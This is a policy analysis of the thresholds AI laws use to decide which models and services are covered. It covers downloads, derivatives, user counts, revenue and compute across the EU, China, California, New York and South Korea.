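Derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model, are another sign of influence. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as Llama had, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. That implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Different definitions may explain much of the gap between these Qwen counts, since Hugging Face's figure in March was 113,000,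 or over 200,000 if it included every model that mentioned Qwen in its labels.

DeepSeek seems to have far fewer derivatives than Qwen. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 and all Chinese developers together for 70%, which leaves about 1% for DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the labels on 1.86 million models to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants. IBM may not know who made the fifth-generation models or how many people use them. The trees are incomplete because they depend on developers naming the model they started from.

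### Can a regulator use public counts?

Röttger and colleagues reject download counts partly because a regulator could not use them to tell when a model's current use had risen above a threshold or fallen back below it. Public counts also cover the whole world, while the AI Act concerns the EU. Some public measures can be manipulated, although the paper's examples are forum posts and social media mentions, not downloads.

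Downloads look easy to manipulate too. A program sending ten requests a second would add about 26 million downloads in 30 days, more than R1's total, unless Hugging Face filtered them out. Companies usually want to stay below a regulatory threshold, but one could use such a program to push a competitor above it.

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that logs requests for an organisation's models, including the country and a scrambled user ID or IP address. A developer could use this log to estimate how many different people or companies in the EU had downloaded its models. But the log covers only the developer's own repositories, so it misses downloads of versions published by others. According to The AI Wire, Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF file format. The log also doesn't count people who use a model through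 another company's service. If an American cloud company downloads a model once and serves it to a million Europeans, the log records one download from the US.

Download counts are the only broad measure that gives any sign of privately hosted copies, which is the best argument for using them. If a ministry runs Qwen on its own servers, neither Alibaba nor a cloud company sees the conversations. Under the reporting method that Röttger and colleagues propose, the ministry would report its own users if it had enough of them, but the regulator might not know that the ministry should be reporting. A high download count shows that many private copies could exist, but not how many people use them, because the ministry's copy counts the same as a hobbyist's.

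Hosting companies' logs are a better substitute where they exist, since a host knows which accounts used which model and usually where the customers are. The logs probably capture most use of R1, which needs expensive hardware, but much less use of a small Qwen model that runs on a laptop.

Public summaries of these logs are less useful because they usually report the number of tokens, not users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of open and closed models rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The number of users may not have grown a hundredfold, since a software agent can process far more text than a person chatting. Longpre and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter has a limited user base and attracts people who want models that aren't available through an API elsewhere.

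Scientific papers can reveal models that universities run privately, but only when researchers publish. All these public measures are best used as a first filter. A regulator could use downloads and derivatives to choose a few dozen model families, then ask the companies that host them for user numbers.

### Whose reach does a derivative add to?

DeepSeek also released smaller models made by "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on text that R1 generated, and it did the same with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. By May 2026, the Qwen version had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1, and the Llama version had 4.6 million.

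A regulator could count these two derivatives separately or add them to the total for an original model, which could be either the model that supplied the parameters or the one that generated the training text. The table uses Lambert and Brand's download figures, in millions, because nobody has published user numbers for the whole family. For Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the figures are for the "Instruct" versions, which the original developers trained to follow instructions.

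| Original model | Derivatives counted separately | Added to the source of the parameters | Added to the source of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2 | 46.9 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9 | 16.5 | 11.9 |

No model passes a threshold of 40 million if each is counted separately. Alibaba's model passes if derivatives are counted toward the model that supplied their parameters, and DeepSeek's passes if derivatives are counted toward the model that produced their training text.

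Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit either the derivative or its base model, and use both methods. Merged models can also lead to double counting. If a merger of a Qwen model and a Llama model has a million users and both base models get full credit, the two families together gain two million users.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so fine-tuning a whole model reaches that threshold at about a third of the original data, or about 4.9 trillion tokens for R1. A company that fine-tuned R1 on a billion tokens of customer emails would use about one five-thousandth of that amount.

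The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this test. Merging models or converting them to another format takes hardly any training compute. The groups behind over 22% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' study would therefore not become providers through that work, however many people used their versions.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute must instead use a fixed level of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is in the stricter tier, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The second level can be very strict because, for a model like R1, a third of the estimated compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times the fixed level.

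The guidelines do not specify which model's reach should include a derivative's users. If a modification is too small to make the modifier a new provider, those users could count towards the original model or not be counted at all. Counting them towards the original makes more sense. Otherwise, a hundred lightly modified versions with 500,000 users each could reach 50 million people without any model appearing to have wide reach.

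But the original developer should be able to show that a derivative behaves differently, because fine-tuning can remove a bias or introduce one. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent. However, they compared details such as licences and languages, not behaviour, so their result does not show whether derivatives inherit biases.

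If a model is in the stricter tier and someone modifies it using more than a third of its original training compute, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. So if the Commission designated R1 partly for its reach, a version modified this heavily would enter the stricter tier even if it had no users.

### Duties a developer can meet after release

The guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model to a site like Hugging Face, rather than the site, as the model's provider. If the licence is free and open-source, the developer does not have to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemptions end if the model enters the stricter tier, but the developer can still write the documents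 and appoint the representative after release.

The developer can also evaluate the model and its popular derivatives after release, since both are public. Reporting serious incidents is harder because the developer does not see what happens on other people's computers and would have to rely on users, hosts and the press. It can protect its official repository from tampering but can no longer protect the parameters from theft.

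Reducing risks is the hardest duty because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, which suggests that many people would move to a new version fairly soon. But 13 of the site's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, according to The AI Wire, so some old models stay in use for years.

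A developer could try to learn how widely its model is used by writing a licence that requires companies with many users to report their numbers. Meta's Llama licences already require separate permission for companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The Commission does not treat a licence with such a limit as free and open-source, and a reporting clause would probably disqualify a licence too. This would make no difference for a model in the stricter tier, because the open-source exemptions do not apply there.

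Enforcing the reporting clause would be difficult, however. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive with each generation of derivatives, sometimes in conflict with the original terms, so the clause could disappear after a few modifications.

Designation would probably affect the developer's next update more than copies already in circulation. Updates from the same pre-training run count as the same model, and the Commission expects thorough risk assessments before key decisions about that model. If the Commission had designated R1 soon after release, DeepSeek would have had to assess the risks again before publishing the updated R1 in May 2025, while it still controlled the new parameters.

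## Public-facing services and public-opinion influence in Chinese regulation

China's generative AI rules apply to DeepSeek's chatbot because it is open to the public in mainland China, regardless of how many users or downloads it has. If a service has the potential to influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and make a filing with the regulator. This second trigger has no user threshold either, although separate rules for human-like chatbots have had one since July 2026.

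### Services open to the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other government bodies in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They cover services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including services from foreign companies. Providers have duties on training data, content moderation and user complaints, regardless of how many users they have.

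According to the regulator's official Q&A, which the Fushun police (抚顺市公安局) reposted as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the Measures do not cover companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft lacked this exclusion and contained fines, which the final version dropped. PwC's briefing *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the changes as encouragement for innovation.

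In the Q&A, officials justified the rules by citing false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and discrimination. They also said they were carrying out instructions from Xi Jinping, who had told the Communist Party's Politburo to support general AI while guarding against its risks. The exclusion fits both aims, since a company can experiment freely until it offers a product to outsiders.

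### Public opinion and social mobilization

The second trigger applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a phrase that predates chatbots. Under earlier rules on online news, translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, a similar test determined how thoroughly new technology was assessed.

In November 2018 the CAC based a general set of provisions for internet services on the phrase. In Creemers's translation (2018, *Translation*), the definition in Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, "information sharing" and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). It also covers any other service that provides "public opinion expression channels" or has "the capacity to incite the public to engage in specific activities".

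This definition sets no minimum size. The 2018 provisions treat growth as a reason for a new assessment, but only when a "markedly increasing" user base greatly changes a service's influence on public opinion or its capacity for mobilization. They give no number, so a company has to judge when its growth is large enough. It then has 30 working days to submit a report. For a new service or feature, the report is due before launch.

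Later rules reused the phrase for particular technologies. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) summarise the rules of 2022 and January 2023 in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available in English from AGORA) extended the trigger to generative AI.

| In force from | What the rules cover | What the phrase triggers |
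|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Internet information services | A security self-assessment and a report to the internet regulator and police |
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | A security assessment and an algorithm filing |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, voices, images and video | An algorithm filing, including by companies that supply the technology |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | A security assessment and an algorithm filing |

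A chatbot fits the 2018 definition less well than a forum does, because it answers one person at a time and its users can't read one another's conversations or organise a protest through it. The best argument for including it is that one model answers millions of people and could influence them all in the same direction, which is the concern Röttger and colleagues had about reach.

Officials seem to read the phrase very broadly. In July and August 2026 the CAC's register of generative AI services gained seven that run on phones, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Apple has filed Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and extended the filing to tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A phone feature that rewrites emails is very different from a discussion forum, but some companies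 may file just to be safe, so an entry in the register doesn't prove that officials considered the service influential.

The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment and a filing for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final Measures narrowed the wording of that duty by adding the phrase about public opinion, but the range of services in the register suggests that the duty narrowed much less in practice.

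### From testing to a filing number

A provider first tests its own service. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in a February 2024 technical document, which later became the basis for a national standard. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering these risks, tries at least 1,000 of them on the model and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those it tries.

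In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another sample, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

The provider then submits its assessment and other documents to its provincial internet regulator, and the national CAC completes the filing. This filing is separate from the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, which allow a company to file up to ten working days after its service starts (English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, in *Translation*).

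Filing works more like an approval than a simple notification. Beijing's regulator had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026, partly by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing is also the largest centre for these filings, with 325 filed services by 28 October, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about a quarter of the national total.

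Apps that directly call a model someone else has already filed need only a lighter registration with the local regulator. The CAC's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives total filings and registrations as of 31 October 2026. The table adds earlier totals from 第一财经 and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures come from subtracting the 2025 additions MLex reports.

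| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October, regulators registered 224 apps and functions and completed 133 filings, while in 2025 filings were ahead. The services had more than 700 million users by then, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. Neither register requires a provider to have a minimum share of those users.

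Every app or feature already online should display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses. This solves part of the problem that Röttger and colleagues faced when they tried to count a model's users across other companies' products. Chinese regulators can list the registered apps that rely on each filed model, which is close to a measure that the Spanish presidency suggested for the EU AI Act in 2023. But the list doesn't include user numbers, so an app with 20 million users counts the same as one with 200.

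The lighter route also assumes that a model behaves much the same in every app. This is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings but less safe for an app that tells the model to play a jealous partner, because the tests behind the original filing may not have covered such conversations. A company that fine-tunes a model and runs its own version presumably needs a full filing, since it no longer calls the filed model directly. If so, the Chinese rule is much stricter than the EU's, which few modifications are large enough to trigger.

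### User thresholds for human-like chatbots

In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for "human-like interactive" AI, such as companion chatbots. Article 21 of the draft, which 环球网 reproduces, required a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The CAC and four other bodies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

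The final text keeps both numbers, now in Article 22, as シティユーワ法律事務所's full Japanese translation shows (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The rules cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are outside the rules if they don't involve such interaction.

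These rules apply to a service regardless of how many users it has. A provider must carry out an assessment when it launches a human-like service or adds such a feature, so the user threshold mainly requires another assessment after the service has grown. The second assessment can use evidence that didn't exist at launch. Article 23 requires providers to examine how many users they have, how old those users are, how long they spend on the service, and how well the service recognises users in a crisis.

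The threshold is much lower than the one in the Digital Services Act. In China, 100,000 monthly users is about one person in 14,000, while the European threshold is one in ten. But a Chinese provider that passes the threshold only has to write a report for the provincial regulator, which is far less than designation requires in Europe.

A company may pass one threshold and not the other. An app with 1.2 million accounts but only 30,000 people still using it passes only the registration threshold. A new app with 150,000 accounts, all active in its first month, passes only the monthly-use threshold. The measures don't define "registered" or "active", and they don't average monthly use over a longer period, so a short burst of popularity seems enough. Article 22 sets no deadline for the report once a service passes a threshold. The deadline of 30 working days in the 2018 provisions might apply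 to services that those provisions also cover.

Counting users should still be easier than it was for Zalando. Under Article 12, providers must have users register and give their age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact. A provider that complies will have a list of its users, although one person may hold several accounts.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $15,000, or $30,000 when a violation harms someone's life or health. Losing access to the market is a much greater threat. Regulators can order a provider to stop its service, and app stores must check assessments and filings and reject apps that break the rules.

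User numbers also make the duty more predictable. The law firm 汉坤 (2025) (Han Kun), commenting on the draft, considered it easy to judge whether a service had launched or passed a user threshold. It thought the other triggers, such as a "major change" to the service or a possible effect on national security, left more room for interpretation. The final version also keeps those triggers, and provincial regulators can order an assessment even if none of them applies.

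Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) similarly argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures don't clearly define the central concepts or the regulated parties. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter when one company runs a companion app on another company's model. They also propose a system for testing risks in advance.

### Acting before there are users

A trigger that operates before launch avoids delays like the ten months between OpenAI's user count and ChatGPT's designation. An assessment at launch might catch a chatbot's false claims about an epidemic before users read them, but only if the test includes the right questions. A filing also doesn't show how the service will behave after large numbers of people have tried to misuse it.

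The Chinese triggers also cover models that a compute threshold would miss. Suppose a phone maker trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the AI Act's threshold for its stricter tier. If the company offers the model to the public in China as a writing assistant, it will probably have to file the model.

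This coverage burdens services that never become popular. A start-up may wait two months for permission to launch a chatbot that attracts few users. Under the Digital Services Act, the same company could launch it immediately. China's lighter registration reduces the burden for companies that build on a filed model, but not for those that develop their own.

Chinese scholars also defend early intervention for companion services. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft measures with laws in New York and California. In this account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), Chen Liang, who heads an AI law school in Chongqing, expects the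 rules to push companies away from designs that maximise immersion and keep users coming back.

These are good reasons to examine some products early, but not to select those products by their possible influence on public opinion. A company can check whether it has 100,000 users, but neither it nor the regulator can measure its "social mobilization capacity" in the same way. If the company decides that the phrase doesn't apply and officials disagree, it risks losing its service, so filing is usually the safer choice. Companies near a European user threshold have the opposite incentive.

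The system also relies on companies to file on their own initiative. During a campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the July issue of 植德律师事務所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. That is over seven times the number of entries in the two registers at the end of August. Many of the products may have broken other rules, such as those on labelling or prohibited content, so the figure doesn't measure how many should have filed. But it suggests that the registers cover only some of the AI products available to the public.

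### Political security and product safety

The same assessment covers user safety and political control. The 2018 provisions required a company to examine its protection of personal data, its checks on users' real identities, its records of what they posted and the "risk of losing control over social mobilization". It also had to show that it could give technical help to the police and national security bodies.

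David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group, argued in 2018 that "security" in those provisions meant security for the government and the Communist Party rather than for internet users. He thought the leadership had repeatedly had to react to new services such as Weibo and WeChat, and now wanted to be prepared for the next ones. On this reading, the clauses on new technology and fast user growth are meant to give early warning of a loss of political control.

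Officials have been fairly open about this aim. In 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a Q&A on online audio and video, the regulator pointed to 759 million users of online video and warned that deepfakes could create "political security risks" as well as harm individuals. 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), the CAC's July 2026 redraft of the general rules for internet services, would require services to uphold the Party's leadership and their staff to follow the correct political direction. Bandurski and the regulator largely agree on what the rules are for, and disagree more about whether that purpose is legitimate.

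Article 8 of the 2026 measures on human-like AI combines the two purposes. It prohibits content that encourages suicide, designs that foster emotional dependence, and manipulation that leads users into bad decisions. It also prohibits content that promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of the past that challenge the Party's version. A companion chatbot that handled suicidal users well could still fail its assessment because of how it discussed history.

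The filing totals are poor evidence about safety. They show that 1,245 services completed the process, but not how many companies fixed a dangerous product and how many only removed political answers. The public notice gives no test results. Another country could copy the timing of the Chinese system without its political tests, for example by requiring companies to check for fraud or self-harm before launch. It would still need a clearer way to decide which services to cover.

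### What stays outside the public test

Neither trigger covers a model that a company uses only internally. A company could use its strongest model for a year to write software and design new models, then offer the public a weaker one, and only the weaker one would fall under the Interim Measures. Latham & Watkins expects the same limit for the human-like AI rules, since internal use and research don't involve a service to "the public".

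Public availability is a sensible test when the danger is that a chatbot will mislead or upset its users. But like a user count, it triggers no obligations before launch, so it doesn't cover theft, research accidents or misuse by an employee during that period. Other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity may still apply to the company, but they don't require it to file the model as a generative AI service.

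The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that offers a chatbot only to users abroad can fall outside them. Its model could have a hundred million foreign users without appearing in the register.

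## User and revenue numbers in California and South Korea

Chinese filing rules can apply to a public chatbot from its first user. The California AI Transparency Act now also has no user threshold for systems that make images, video or audio. From 2 August 2026, it covered generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, but SB 1000, enacted on 30 September, removed that threshold immediately.

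California still counts users to decide which online platforms must display information about AI-made content. Its law on the most advanced models, SB 53, combines training compute and revenue thresholds. South Korea uses revenue and daily users to decide which foreign AI companies need a local representative.

### California's million-user threshold

The original Transparency Act, SB 942, applied to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that had over 1 million monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California (AGORA, *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, 2024). Visitors counted even if they had no account. The definition did not specify whether one person with two devices counted once or twice.

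It was also unclear whether the million people had to be in California. The words "within the geographic boundaries of the state" describe where the public can use the system, not where its users live. On that reading, a foreign image app with 1.1 million users would be covered even if only 5,000 of them were Californians. If all the users had to be in California, the threshold would be far harder to reach, at about one in 40 residents.

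An earlier draft, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, averaged monthly users over the preceding 12 months, but the final law dropped the averaging. An app with 3 million users in December and 200,000 in each of the other 11 months averages about 433,000, so the draft would not have covered it. The final law probably would, because of the app's December users alone.

A covered company had to put a hidden, machine-readable label in images, video and audio made by its system. The label identified the company, the system and the time of creation. The company also had to let users add a visible label, and it had to offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system. These duties did not apply to text, so a text-only chatbot could pass the threshold and have nothing to label.

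Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a new violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A company that ignored one duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county lawyers can sue. While the threshold was in force, they would presumably also have had to prove how many users the system had.

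### Why lawmakers deleted it

The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, gives two reasons for removing the threshold of one million users, one of which is to cover people who download and modify open-source systems. For example, someone could remove the labelling step from a popular image model and offer the modified version to 20,000 people, well below the threshold.

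Dropping the user threshold made sense because a deepfake can do serious harm even if hardly anyone uses the tool that made it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes fake nude images of 16 pupils that circulated at a Californian middle school in 2024. It also reports that websites for making such images received more than 200 million visits in six months of that year. A threshold for each system can miss many small services that together reach a large audience.

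The other reason was cost. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that adding labels is cheap compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trained its own model, but less so for a hobbyist who spent $50 fine-tuning someone else's. SB 1000 helps small providers by letting them direct users to another company's checking tool. It also removes the duty to offer visible labels, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), and exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

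The Assembly committee had no opposition on file in June, though the industry group TechNet wanted an exemption for business customers. The Build, a software developer's blog, was more critical. Its post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, written before the bill passed, estimates that the old threshold covered about a dozen companies. Without that threshold, anyone who publishes a modified image model that Californians can download may be covered.

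The change could also affect sites such as Hugging Face. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers model downloads may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required labels. The old threshold would have covered few models, but the rule could now cover nearly every public image, video or audio model. The Build predicts that sites will filter uploads or block Californian visitors instead of checking each model.

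That may be too pessimistic, because the rule covers only what a site knows. But the law is unclear about open-weight models. It requires labels that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, and anyone with a model's parameters and code can often remove the labelling step. If such models are exempt on feasibility grounds, the deletion achieves little for the modified systems that lawmakers wanted to cover; otherwise, many developers may be unable to comply.

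California kept a user threshold for companies that distribute content. The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), defines a large online platform as a public social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine that "exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months". The definition doesn't mention an average, so one month above 2 million may be enough. It also doesn't require those users to be in California.

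From January 2027 these platforms must detect standard labels in the content they distribute and show users what the labels contain. A threshold makes more sense for platforms than for tools, because a label shown on a larger site helps more people. A fake image made with a small tool still needs a label if it spreads on a large platform.

Washington State has adopted a similar law, HB 1170. The Senate committee's analysis quotes a campaign group that says the law mirrors California's Act, including the visible labels that California has since dropped.

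### SB 53 combines compute and revenue

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) first defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is the same as in Biden's rescinded executive order and ten times the one in the EU AI Act (DLA Piper, 2025). The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

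A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition is not limited to revenue from AI or from California.

| Training compute | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or less | No duties | No duties |
| More than 10^26 operations | Basic release reports and incident reports | The same, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

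Under SB 53, frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also follow their own published framework and review it every year. Revenue also affects the penalties. The California Legislature's analysis describes fines of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that breaks its lighter duties may face little direct punishment under the bill.

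SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with both high training compute and high revenue, so a company that meets just one of these conditions is exempt from them. The law places no duties at all on a company that earns $20 billion a year but has only trained efficient models, using no more than 10^26 operations each, however many people use its products.

The other is a well-funded company with few sales. At the optimistic rental rate Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. Investors can fund such a run long before the company earns $500 million. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become "large" only in January 2028.

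Lawmakers deliberately excluded smaller companies. In SB 53's findings, they referred to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A small developer could cause such an incident, so revenue is a better measure of a developer's ability to pay for the paperwork than of the danger it poses.

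User and revenue numbers do not show the settings in which people use a model. When Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, he objected that it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether systems were deployed in high-risk environments, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53 also does not consider whether a model's customers include hospitals or power companies. But it mostly requires disclosure, which makes a crude trigger easier to defend.

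### Claude models below the compute threshold

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 are below SB 53's compute threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the compute totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so they are close to what SB 53 counts. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more compute.

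One model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but SB 53's duties concern only its frontier models. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue releases one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and nine trained with 8 × 10^25. Its safety framework and release reports have to cover only the first model, even if one of the other nine is more capable. If the company had never trained the first model, it would have no duties under SB 53.

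A threshold of 10^25 would cover all ten models. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has argued for the lower threshold since June 2026, according to 凤凰网. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold could affect it more than most. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

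The technology investor David Sacks objected in October to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a point about compute, since many start-ups can afford a training run of that size. A revenue test like SB 53's would exempt most of them from the heavier duties, though successful start-ups would lose the exemption as they grew.

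The harm from wrongly covering a start-up depends partly on the duties imposed. Under a reporting rule it would have to write a report, but under a blocking power it could lose its product. Constantin reported in June that Anthropic wanted governments to be able to stop risky releases (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026).

### New York changed from spending to revenue

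The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. The amended law instead uses California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue alongside 10^26 operations, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

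The original test, based on training spending, would have covered more young companies than the revenue test does. It would have covered a start-up that spent $200 million of investors' money on training and earned $50 million, but the revenue test does not. Spending is also closer to the activity that the law regulates, since a company with billions in sales, such as a supermarket chain, may have spent nothing on training a model.

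New York's use of California's number makes compliance easier, since a company needs to work out its size only once for both states. But it also means both laws leave out the same companies. The main duties are similar, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days.

### South Korea's three thresholds

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three levels set by the Act's enforcement decree:

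| What counts | Level | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1 trillion won (about $680 million in January 2026) | Previous year |
| Revenue from AI services | 10 billion won (about $7 million) | Previous year |
| Users in South Korea | 1 million a day, on average | Last three months of the previous year |

The government took these thresholds from an older rule on foreign online services. Press reports in January named OpenAI and Google as companies that exceeded them.

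The representative is the government's contact for the company's safety duties and can ask officials whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI, a category with extra duties. Failing to appoint one carries a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act's safety duties for the most powerful systems depend on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, not on revenue or user numbers.

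South Korea's rule covers far more kinds of company than SB 53's heavier duties do, because meeting any one threshold is enough. A foreign hotel group with an AI booking assistant could be covered because of its total revenue, even if only 50 Koreans used the assistant, and a company with no revenue could be covered if its free chatbot had enough users. Some of the companies covered will matter little, but appointing a representative is a fairly small burden.

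Daily users are harder to accumulate than monthly ones. A service with 15 million monthly users who each open it on two days a month averages about 1 million users a day, the same as a service with 1 million people who use it every day. The daily measure gives more weight to regular use, so it suits concerns about dependence on a chatbot better than concerns about a single false answer.

The user count also has a long delay. A chatbot that launched in January 2026 and attracted 5 million daily users within weeks would not meet the user threshold until the start of 2027, because only users from October to December count. Its 2026 AI revenue would also not count until 2027, although a foreign company with high total revenue in 2025 could be covered at once.

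### Is revenue a better measure than users?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for comparing all three measures.

| Measure | Known before release? | Simple to work out? | Can outsiders check it? |
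|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Fairly | Rarely, because companies keep it secret |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Usually, although affiliates complicate it | Often, from audited accounts |
| Users | No, for a new product | Only with a detailed definition | Rarely |

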